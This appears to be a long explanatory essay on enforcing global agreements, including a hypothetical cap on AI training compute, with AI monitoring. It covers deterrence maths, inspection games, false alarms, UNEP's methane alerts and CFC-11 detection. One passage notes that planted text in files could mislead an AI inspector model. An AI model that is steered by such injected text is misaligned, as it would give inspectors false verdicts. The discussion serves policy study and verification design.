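# Enforcing global agreements with AI monitoring: the surveillance it requires and who controls it

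## What it takes to enforce a global agreement

In an international agreement, states promise each other to do things such as scrap a class of missiles, stop making nerve gas or cut emissions of a pollutant. Each state then wants to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Checking has always required people to visit factories, count missile silos in satellite photographs and compare records. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

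Artificial intelligence (AI) makes much of this work cheaper. Software can go through satellite images, shipping records and computer logs at a scale no staff of inspectors could manage. But whom inspectors have to watch, and how closely, still depends on the agreement. For a missile treaty, they mostly had to watch soldiers and a few arms factories. For newer agreements, including proposed ones on AI itself, much of the evidence is in the files of private companies or known only to their employees.

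*Defection* is breaking an agreement while others keep it, usually in secret. *Monitoring* is collecting information about what a party is doing, for example with cameras, seismometers or inspectors' notes. *Verification* is using that information to judge whether the party is complying, a definition close to the one in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Enforcement* is imposing consequences that outweigh what a party gains by defecting. Verification and enforcement often belong to different bodies. In nuclear non-proliferation, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

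### Observe, infer, judge, penalise

Every enforcement system has four stages: someone observes, someone works out from the observations what probably happened, someone decides whether it counts as a breach, and someone penalizes the breach.

Suppose most governments sign a treaty that bans anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Training is the phase in which a model learns from data, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the treaty limits how much computation can be used to train any one model. A company in Arden, an invented country that has signed the treaty, owns a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. The company has declared to the treaty body that the chips run an existing chatbot for customers.

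The first steps in monitoring a data center are easy. Other governments can see the building in satellite images, export records show roughly how many chips went into it, and a meter on the power line shows that the chips are running day and night. None of this is evidence of a violation, because running a popular chatbot would look the same.

If each chip manages 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, the site performs 10²⁰ a second and could reach the cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. This calculation shows what the company could do in that time but not what it did, and Baker and colleagues describe the step from locating a data centre to knowing its use as a large leap. Inspectors have to check that the chips are doing the declared work, that no chips in the building are doing anything else, and that Arden has no undeclared second data centre. A careful cheater will exploit whichever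 check is weakest, so strengthening the other two achieves little.

Suppose the logs show two training runs of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, three weeks apart, on what looks like the same model. The company describes them as separate projects, and they break the cap only if they are counted together. No instrument can settle whether they should be, so somebody has to judge. UNIDIR says a compliance process should be able to determine whether an allegation is genuine or political, whether a breach happened, and whether it was minor or substantial, deliberate or accidental.

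How much doubt to tolerate is also a judgement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, rather than a seismological finding. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

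How well penalties work depends heavily on how early a violation is found. Daley, who analyzes a case similar to the Arden case (a US–Chinese agreement to declare and monitor every training run above a threshold), suggests graduated penalties such as extra inspections or the loss of market access, with the parties agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach. If a forbidden run is discovered on day 40, the threat of these penalties may stop it. If it is discovered on day 130, the model already exists and the company may have copied it elsewhere, so the treaty body can do little to remedy the violation.

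In practice the stages overlap. The same inspection may check routine compliance and investigate an accusation. At the extreme, engineers could design chips that cannot run a prohibited job, which would combine all four stages in one device. Baker and colleagues are wary of tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken with such tools.

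### What AI adds

Monitoring used to be limited by the number of people who could analyse the data. In 2003 UNIDIR warned that sensors produce enormous volumes of data that skilled analysts must ultimately examine, and that even the United States, with the best equipment, struggled to use all of its data in time. Reading sensor data is the most obvious job for AI, such as comparing this week's image of a building site with last week's or picking out a methane plume in a satellite scan. Sensor data is already plentiful. The organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 facilities. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, inspectors working for an international institution used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one state to another.

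AI can also sift records. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an oversight body that obtains an institution's internal data and has AI compare it with the institution's public claims, flagging the type and severity of each mismatch. No human would read most of the data. In Arden, the AI would check chip deliveries, electricity bills and job logs against the company's declaration. Forethought thinks decent reliability is possible with current systems, but warns that too many false alarms across very large datasets could make the output hard to trust. A system that wrongly flags one record in a thousand would raise a thousand false alarms from a million honest records. Forethought also notes that an institution that is actively cheating may doctor the data it hands over.

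The most ambitious use of AI is as the inspector itself. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which a language model reads private data and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The model's controlling software runs inside a sealed area of a processor that neither side can tamper with. Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a cap of forty questions limits the leak to 80 bits, far too little to copy a company's code.

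Rowstron tried the system on the published code behind 21 computer science papers. When the questioner had the wrong paper, the system reported a mismatch every time. On three other questions about the code alone, such as whether it looked complete, 18 answers changed between the two rounds although the code had not. Rowstron attributes these changes to borderline cases, which seems fair. They hardly matter for reviewing papers, but similar inconsistency would be a bigger problem in international inspections, where each verdict may be an accusation against a government. The test also emulated the secure hardware. In addition, the owner of the data could plant text in the files to mislead the model, although the attempt would leave a signed trace.

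One reason to want machine inspectors anyway is that an inspectorate would have trouble hiring people who understand what they are inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at the leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million.

However, the same tools can help a cheater find better ways to hide a run, and they can help a monitor learn far more from compliance data than whether a party is complying. In Daley's example, an analyst might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments from routine reports on chip use.

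### States, firms and people

Arden's government made the promise in the invented treaty, but it holds hardly any of the evidence of whether it is complying. It can open its export files and its own military computing to inspection. The chip inventory and job logs belong to the company, and only the engineers know what the second training run was for. Enforcing an agreement that binds only states may therefore still require monitoring firms and individuals as well.

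The balance depends partly on how high the threshold is set. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to operations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and note that checking smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware. A high threshold therefore spares ordinary computer owners, but it still affects employees, because three of the six approaches to verification in their proposals rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three also need the least preparation, since serious research problems remain with the hardware-based methods, so an agreement signed soon would probably rely on people more than its designers would like.

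The interests at stake also differ. *Privacy* is a person's control over what others know about them. It matters to the engineers in those interviews and to customers whose conversations sit in the company's logs. Firms and laboratories want to *do business and research without exposing their secrets*, such as a new training method or the finished model itself. UNIDIR records that chemical companies feared leaks, bad publicity and lost working time before inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began, and that their initial fears did not come true. That is encouraging, though a chemical inspector looks for banned substances and has little need to understand what makes a firm's process profitable.

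*Freedom from arbitrary power* means not being subject to someone who can punish at will. Privacy safeguards do little to protect it. Even if a monitoring system leaked nothing, a company or a dissident could still be dependent on whoever decides which alerts to pursue.

### Why dual-use technology brings inspectors closer

A technology is dual-use if it has both permitted and prohibited applications. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Almost everything is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) splits the concept into two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how far military and civilian development diverge, where and how people deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert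 it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is low, and that access does more damage when integration is high, because they will see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Scholars call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies this way and compared the result with the record of arms control:

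| | Narrow range of uses | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspections or national intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

The researchers classified each case by their own judgment and deliberately left out politics. The classification is best read as a measure of how much the technology itself makes an agreement harder to negotiate.

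Large-scale AI is hard to place in the table. A cluster of 100,000 chips is conspicuous, but it may do permitted research, run commercial products and serve an intelligence agency. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what a verifier of AI limits would want to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Sales records and satellites can help locate the chips, but learning how a firm uses them requires access to its operations, and finding out what a model can do requires testing it.

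Negotiators have some say in how far down that list inspectors must go, because they choose the rule. UNIDIR observes that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, since any banned item is then a violation, and that this helped lead to a complete ban in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A cap in FLOP also simplifies inspection, because inspectors have to count operations but don't have to decide whether a model is dangerous. However, as training methods improve, a run that stays under the cap may produce a model the cap was meant to prevent.

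### The case for enforcement and the case against

Those who want strong enforcement argue that a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats gives up an advantage and is no safer. A state that expects this may refuse to sign. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the gains from cheating could look large enough for a state to spend billions of dollars evading inspection. Voluntary restraint has a poor record even among companies. Baker and colleagues cite leading AI developers that fell short of their own safety commitments. Enforcement doesn't require perfect detection. UNIDIR argues that even modest verification deters cheating because a cheater can never be sure of going unnoticed, although verification can do little about a state that doesn't mind being caught.

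Detection could also become too good. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that law has always been only partly enforced because human institutions have limited capacity. AI could allow “perfect enforcement”, in which authorities discover and punish even trivial breaches. Civil disobedience would become nearly impossible, and people trying to challenge a bad law in court might be punished before they could be heard. A company or government that controlled the AI would gain unusual legal power. Cost used to limit mass surveillance, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the money and labour needed to sustain it.

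For relations between states, the historical record gives more support to the worry about weak enforcement. Many treaties let one party demand a special inspection of another. States could use this right to harass each other, but UNIDIR found in 2003 that they had rarely used it and had not abused it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that such inspections tend not to happen when the suspected state has a powerful patron. But this record covers a small number of human inspectors visiting governments that could object. It provides little evidence about continuous automated monitoring of firms and their staff, where Kolt's argument is strongest.

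The same treaty may therefore be too weak to stop a determined government and still strong enough to frighten an engineer. A high compute threshold limits the danger to individuals by keeping most people out of scope, but governments could lower it later. Baker and colleagues expect that checking small-scale computing would need more precise methods, which offers some protection, at least until those methods improve.

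## How the chance of being caught changes the choice to cheat

Suppose the company in Arden values a forbidden training run at 100, in whatever unit it keeps its accounts. If nobody notices the run, the company keeps the 100. If the treaty body notices in time, the company loses the model and pays a penalty. Write g for the gain, F for the penalty and p for the detection probability. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)g − pF, and complying is worth zero. Cheating stops paying when pF is larger than (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

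p > g / (g + F).

To deter cheating, the penalty F must exceed g(1 − p)/p, where g is the gain from cheating and p is the chance of detection. If the gain is 100, the penalty must exceed 900 when the chance of detection is 10%, but only about 5.3 when it is 95%.

### Surer detection, milder penalties

A penalty of nine times the gain could bankrupt a firm, and because courts and treaty bodies make mistakes, they would eventually impose it on an innocent party. If AI raises the probability of detection to 95%, a much smaller fine deters just as well. This is the best argument for AI monitoring from the standpoint of liberty, but it means monitoring everyone more closely so that the few who are punished face milder penalties.

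The economics behind the argument comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. He then looked for the mix of policing and punishment that costs society least. Better police technology, such as fingerprinting or computer control, lowers the penalty in that mix, but may or may not raise the detection rate. Becker thought this might explain why punishments grew milder as policing improved.

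The same model also explains why penalties can be harsh. Police and courts cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose ruinous fines on those few. Becker saw something like this in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where few offenders were caught and sentences were severe. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and governments might also balk at ruinous sanctions on a trading partner. Cheap detection removes the financial reason for severity, but a legislature or treaty conference would still have to lower the penalties.

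The only difference between Becker's offender and the Arden company is that the offender keeps the proceeds after paying the fine. The penalty must therefore exceed g/p, which is higher than the threshold for the Arden company by exactly the gain, g.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed if the cheater loses the gain | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 1,000 |
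| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 105.3 |

At low detection rates, the penalty needed to deter cheating is about the same whether a caught cheater keeps the forbidden thing or loses it. At a 95% detection rate, the penalty must be twenty times larger if the cheater keeps it, so the mild penalties in the middle column are enough only if it is taken away.

Research on crime supports the emphasis on detection. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the evidence, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult sentences. In California, people facing 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, a reduction that probably wasn't worth the cost of the extra imprisonment. By contrast, in a randomised trial, the threat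 of even a short time in jail made people pay overdue fines, because jail was both likely and unpleasant. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for lawmakers from the US National Institute of Justice, calls certainty “vastly more powerful” than punishment, but it draws on an earlier review by Nagin and so adds little independent support. All of this evidence concerns individuals, so it probably applies better to an engineer than to a defence ministry.

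### When the inspector has a choice too

An inspectorate can raise or lower the probability of detection by changing how often it inspects. It would rather not spend money inspecting parties that are complying, but if it never inspects, they have a strong incentive to cheat. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. The field grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

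In the simplest version no fixed habit lasts. If the inspector always looks, the other side complies and the inspections are a waste. If the inspector then stops, the other side starts cheating. The only stable outcome, or *equilibrium*, has both sides acting at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the two rates. Let c be the cost of an inspection and λ the chance that an inspection exposes a violation in progress. Then

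cheating rate = c / [λ(g + F)]

inspection rate = g / [λ(g + F)].

Suppose cheating brings a gain of 100 and a penalty of 300 if caught, and an inspection costs 32 and has an 80% chance of detecting a violation. The inspected party then cheats 10% of the time, and the inspector inspects 31% of the time. The overall chance of catching a violation is 80% of 31%, or 25%, which equals the threshold g/(g + F) from the deterrence condition.

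If AI cuts the cost of an inspection tenfold, cheating falls to 1%, but the inspection rate stays at 31% because it doesn't depend on cost. If inspections were any more frequent, nobody would cheat, and the inspector would have a reason to cut back. More accurate inspections do lower the rate. If λ rises from 80% to 100%, the inspector needs to inspect only 25% of the time. In this model, spending on more accurate inspections is therefore better for privacy than spending on cheaper ones.

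Real inspectorates may not behave this way. In the model, they cut back only because inspections cost money, and if an AI system can read logs for almost nothing, they have little reason to stop. The model also counts only the inspector's expenses, not what an honest party loses when outsiders see its secrets. That loss matters a great deal in arms control.

In the formula above, a larger penalty reduces cheating, but only because this inspector keeps the fine and so gains more from catching someone. If the inspector receives none of the fine, the cheating rate becomes c/(λg), which doesn't depend on the penalty. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also report the political scientist George Tsebelis's result that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. A treaty inspectorate isn't funded by fines, so Tsebelis's result seems to fit it better. Heavier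 penalties would then let it inspect less often without making violations rarer.

An inspectorate can escape this by committing in advance to a random schedule, announcing the odds of a visit but not the dates. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and faces a party that can count them. The motivating case is the theft of nuclear material in several small steps, where the last step is worth the most because it completes a bomb. If the inspector commits to the right odds, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain.

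Once the inspector has used the last visit, the inspected party can cheat safely. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use within four quarters, the inspected party intends a single violation, and the penalty equals the gain. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector visits with probability 1/5 in the first quarter and, if the visit is still unused, 1/4 in the second and 1/3 in the third. An inspector who still has the visit can use it in the fourth. The visit is gone before the final quarter three times out of five, leaving the inspected party free to cheat. Automated monitoring that runs all year has no last visit, which may be a bigger advantage than its low price.

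### Detection in time

Under the deterrence condition, a violation counts as detected only if someone notices it early enough to act. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that states are not turning civilian material into weapons, have the most developed rules on what early enough means. Their founding document, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets the aim of “timely detection” of the diversion of “significant quantities” of material, and of deterrence “by the risk of early detection”.

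A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary pairs these amounts with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and with a *timeliness goal*, the target time for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
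|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The closer a material is to being usable in a bomb, the more often inspectors have to visit. But a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb's parts about three weeks before the one-month detection goal expired, although it would still have to assemble the weapon. The IAEA glossary gives these goals for states in which the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work, and allows longer ones elsewhere. Its 2022 edition relies less on uniform rules and describes plans for each state, with targets such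 as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period.

The founding document also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, inspectors therefore only have to show that material is missing, not find out what the state wanted it for. This spares the state a good deal of prying, and drafters of other agreements could copy this provision.

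A forbidden run by the Arden company would take 116 days, so it must be caught within that time. If inspectors come once a year on a random day and always recognise a forbidden run in progress, they have a 32% chance of catching it, and the penalty must exceed about 214 to deter cheating. If an automated check runs every 30 days instead, with only a 50% chance of spotting the run each time, a run that starts just after one check faces three more. The chance of catching it rises to 87.5%, and a penalty of about 14 is enough. This assumes that the checks are independent. In practice, a trick that hides the run from the first check will often hide it from the next two, so the true chance of catching it would be lower.

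If the run is discovered on day 130, after it has finished, the right-hand column of the earlier table applies, and even a 95% chance of detection requires a penalty above 105. Late detection therefore removes most of the benefit to liberty, because the treaty body must again threaten heavy penalties.

### A thousand innocent alarms

Checking more often and more widely also produces more mistakes. Suppose an AI system monitors a million activities, such as computing jobs or shipments, of which ten are violations. Suppose it also catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent activities, which would be excellent performance.

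| | Violations | Innocent activities |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Still flagged after a second check | 9.8 | 10 |

The first check flags about 1,010 activities, and about 1,000 of them are innocent. An accusation based on it alone would be wrong 99 times in 100. Violations are so rare, ten against a million honest activities, that even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

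A second check that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases reduces the list to about ten guilty and ten innocent parties, which is few enough for human investigators to handle. But the second check has to examine all 1,010 parties, and the thousand innocent ones may have to hand over job logs or private messages. The second check must also make different mistakes from the first. If the same model reads the same records again, it will probably repeat its errors.

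Nuclear inspectors face the same problem on a smaller scale. The IAEA's 2001 glossary puts the false-alarm rate for its material accounts at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that staff must investigate. At a rate of 5%, 200 accounts would produce up to ten false alarms, and a million activities would produce up to 50,000. The glossary counts a 90% chance of detection as high and 20% as low. Making an alarm less sensitive flags fewer innocent parties but misses more guilty ones. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe one approach from research on inspection games, which is to set the tolerable false-alarm rate first and then choose the test that works best against the cleverest cheater.

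Successful deterrence makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If a higher chance of detection cuts violations from ten to one, the first check still flags about a thousand innocent activities, but only one violation. In the inspection game, too, cheaper inspections reduce cheating but don't change the inspection rate, so a smaller share of inspections find a violation. Nearly all the activity an effective system investigates will therefore be innocent, and its operators may have little to justify the intrusion except the absence of violations.

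The search for hidden AI data centres has this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the facilities that could host a dangerous training run get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings, and how the number of buildings to check grows, as such a run needs less computing power. In its analysis, searching for hidden sites becomes unworkable before supervising declared sites or tracking new chips does. Lowering the compute threshold therefore makes each alarm weaker evidence of cheating.

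False alarms can also undermine deterrence if they lead to punishment. Let a be the chance that an honest party is penalized by mistake. Complying is then worth −aF instead of zero, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − a)F > (1 − p)g. With a gain of 100 and an even chance of catching a cheater, the penalty must exceed 100 if no innocent parties are punished and 250 if 30% of them are. At an error rate of 0.1%, the effect is negligible. A treaty could therefore deter very well even if a thousand innocent parties were investigated, since the deterrence condition does not include the harm to them.

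### Where the model strains

The condition assumes a cheater who knows the odds and weighs them. States may come fairly close to this. The IAEA's *Safeguarding sensitive nuclear materials* describes a government that would have to weigh the strategic and economic benefits of diversion against the risk and consequences of detection. But people respond to the odds they believe in, and Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a social psychologist's account, finds that the perceived certainty of punishment shapes behaviour most. A monitoring system can't deter people who don't know about it, so an enforcer has to reveal some of what it can see, which may help a cheater hide. Tyler adds that deterrence is a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance, and that other approaches work as well or better at lower cost.

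People also have to know what the rule is. If the rule is as unclear as it was for the Arden company's two training runs, a careful firm can't eliminate the risk of a penalty by complying, and it may give up research that the agreement allows in order to reduce that risk.

Detection is also only the first step towards a penalty. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities, one for each stage from arrest to sentence. Suppose the treaty body has a 95% chance of noticing a violation, a 60% chance of ruling that it was one, and a 50% chance of getting governments to act on the ruling. The overall chance of punishment is then 28.5%. If a cheater who escapes punishment at any stage keeps the gain, the penalty must exceed about 250 instead of 5.3. Alerts bring no response often enough in existing systems to make this a practical worry, although there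 are also reasons to leave some breaches unpunished. Better sensors raise only the chance of noticing a violation, and beyond a certain point money would do more good at the other two stages.

The hardest assumption to defend is that some penalty can outweigh the gain. Suppose the largest penalty other governments can credibly impose is 300. A 25% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating for a gain of 100, but the chance has to be above 97% if the gain is 10,000. A decisive military lead might be worth that much or more to a government, and a state that obtained one could defy the penalty altogether, so the penalty shrinks as the gain grows. The only reliable answer is to stop the violation before it succeeds. The IAEA's 2001 glossary describes the level of deterrence its own inspections achieve as “essentially non-quantifiable”.

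An engineer whose share of the gain is 1 rather than 100 has reason to refuse once the personal penalty exceeds 9, even if the chance of detection is only one in ten. A firm falls somewhere between the engineer and the government, unless the government quietly promises to cover any fine, which brings the firm's penalty close to zero. Enforcers may therefore be tempted to target individuals, who are much easier to deter than the governments that give them orders.

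## Monitoring from a distance with satellites and air sampling

A satellite can photograph a gas field without the permission of the country's government, and an air sampler on one country's coast can detect a banned chemical made in another. These methods are therefore the main way to monitor a state that refuses inspectors. They also reveal less about individuals than most other monitoring, at least until someone links the data to a name.

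### From an image to a named company

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellites to look for large leaks of methane, a gas responsible for about 30% of the warming since pre-industrial times. Its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) began as a pilot in January 2023 and started publishing data that December. By 2026 it drew on 35 satellite instruments, according to *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* (Baker, 2026).

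According to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*, analysts first average readings from instruments that cover much of the globe every day to find regions with unusually high methane. They then examine those regions with sharper instruments, including the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, which together photograph the same place about every two days. Each pixel in their images covers an area 20 to 30 metres across, large enough to contain a house, so the images are too coarse to show the people living or working there.

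An AI model then searches the images for plumes. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model compares each new image with the most similar cloud-free one from the previous three months, takes the wind into account, and estimates how likely each pixel is to be part of a plume. Experts labelled 87,929 images by hand to train and test the model, often spending up to five minutes on one image. It now checks about 3,800 sites every day. Over time this gives UNEP a history of each site, which may show when equipment failed but does not identify the workers on shift.

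In a test on 43,529 images from 2024, the model found 79% of about 1,800 plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images that had none. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 1% but found only 58% of the plumes. Across all the test images, these rates give roughly the following numbers.

| Setting | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,430 | 380 | 3,340 |
| Strict | 1,050 | 760 | 420 |

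At the sensitive setting, about seven flags in ten are false. UNEP accepts these errors so that it misses few plumes. At least two analysts independently review each flag, according to a UNEP report quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026). Without the AI, analysts would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes. *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that the AI had flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before the experts looked.

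Staff then work out whose plume it is, which is when the monitoring begins to affect particular people. They have to do this themselves because there is no complete, current list of the world's oil and gas facilities and their owners. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say this rules out fully automatic alerts. The notice to the government includes a picture of the plume, the facility's name and location, its likely owner and operator, the estimated leak rate and the number of earlier detections. The operator also receives a notice if it belongs to UNEP's reporting partnership for oil and gas companies.

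Most of the names are company names. But Irakulis Loitxate (2025) notes that UNEP publishes detections after 30 days, and anyone can then compare the coordinates with other records. Baker did this with the largest source on UNEP's list, a landfill in Chile, and named the firm whose subsidiary runs the site next to the coordinates. UNEP did not confirm the match. Investigating an alert on the ground can also expose people whom no satellite could identify. In Nigeria, operators who investigated two alerts found that vandals had damaged a wellhead.

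### What happened after the alerts

By March 2026 UNEP had notified governments and companies of more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sources in 34 countries, according to *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026). The response rate was only 1% in late 2024 and 12% a year later, according to UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025). It then rose only to 13% by June 2026. UNEP (2026) announced a target of 80% by 2030, a level that only ten countries had reached.

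A response is a reply with information about the leak, not a repair. *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat*, a UN news report by Lennon, overstates the 12% by describing it as alerts that companies and governments acted on. Confirmed fixes are much fewer, though the number has kept rising. UNEP had documented about six by November 2024 and 25 by the 2025 report. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) gives the latest total as 46 sources in 13 countries, five of them added since June. Those 46 are about 3% of the sources in the notices.

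One of the large fixes was at a gas disposal site at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, which had leaked since at least 1999, recently at about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year. UNEP began sending alerts in June 2024, trained Algerian officials and presented the case to them, and the leak stopped on 14 October. The operator confirmed that it had acted on the alerts, and later satellite images showed no plume.

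Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues offer an explanation other than indifference for the low rate of repairs. In the feedback they have received, most plumes came from short events that the operator had permission for, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. Other cases need repairs that will take months or years. The feedback covers only about 170 sources, and operators with a good excuse may be more willing to reply, so the pattern may not hold for the majority who have not replied.

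Response rates also differ enormously between countries. Baker reports that in 2025 UNEP alerted the United States to 350 sources, more than any other country, and that the response rate there was 2%. In Argentina, Mexico and Brazil it was 100%. Argentina's provinces own their natural resources and have used the alerts to enforce their own rules. After one alert, inspectors in Neuquén province found that a site had been releasing unburnt gas, contrary to what the operator had first told them. Yemen, which has no methane detection equipment, also answers every alert, and the official who receives them works for the national oil company. It seems to help when alerts go to someone with authority over the operator, but a handful of countries is too small a sample to establish this.

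None of this tests a binding agreement, because MARS supports the Global Methane Pledge, a non-binding promise by 159 countries to cut their collective methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. Emissions are on course to rise 5% by 2030, according to e-mc2.gr's *International Effort to Curb Emissions of a Climate Super Pollutant Falls Short*. Since the penalty F is zero, the detection probability required for deterrence, g/(g + F), is 100%. The alerts work mainly where the gain g is also close to zero, because the operator didn't know about the leak or can sell the gas it saves.

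The European Union's methane regulation, adopted in 2024, is much closer to an enforceable agreement. It requires oil and gas companies in the EU to search for leaks and generally to attempt repairs within five days of finding them. It also restricts venting and flaring, and phases in measurement requirements for imported fuel. Fines can reach 20% of annual turnover. These obligations are too recent to show how much difference penalties make. The United States is moving the other way. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency announced in October 2026 that it would propose rescinding its Super Emitter Program, under which approved outsiders report large leaks and operators have to investigate.

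### Tracing a banned gas through the air

Air samples exposed a serious breach of the Montreal Protocol, the binding treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty required production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, to end by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline.

Scientists estimate emissions of a gas by comparing the change in the amount in the atmosphere with the amount that should have broken down. CFC-11 survives for about 50 years on average, so a stock of 5 million tonnes should lose about 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the stock falls by only 40,000 tonnes, someone must have released 60,000 tonnes. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) applied a more careful version of this calculation to samples from remote stations around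 the world. It found that annual emissions were about 13,000 tonnes higher after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production.

Remote stations can show that somebody is cheating but not where. To locate the source, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When CFC-11 concentrations spiked, weather models showed where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from regions with no station downwind.

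The emissions then fell. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), Park and colleagues estimated that the region released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 fewer than in a typical year between 2014 and 2017. A companion study by Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

This is probably the best evidence that remote monitoring can help end a violation of a global treaty, though the air samples didn't do it alone. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, and the Chinese government carried out its own inspections. Nobody can say how much each of the three contributed to the fall in emissions. Detection was also slow. Emissions began rising around 2013, but the first paper appeared in 2018.

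A flask of air contains no personal information, and even the best analysis could only narrow the source to a couple of provinces. Investigators learned which firms were responsible by talking to the people who ran them.

### Fishing boats and forest clearings

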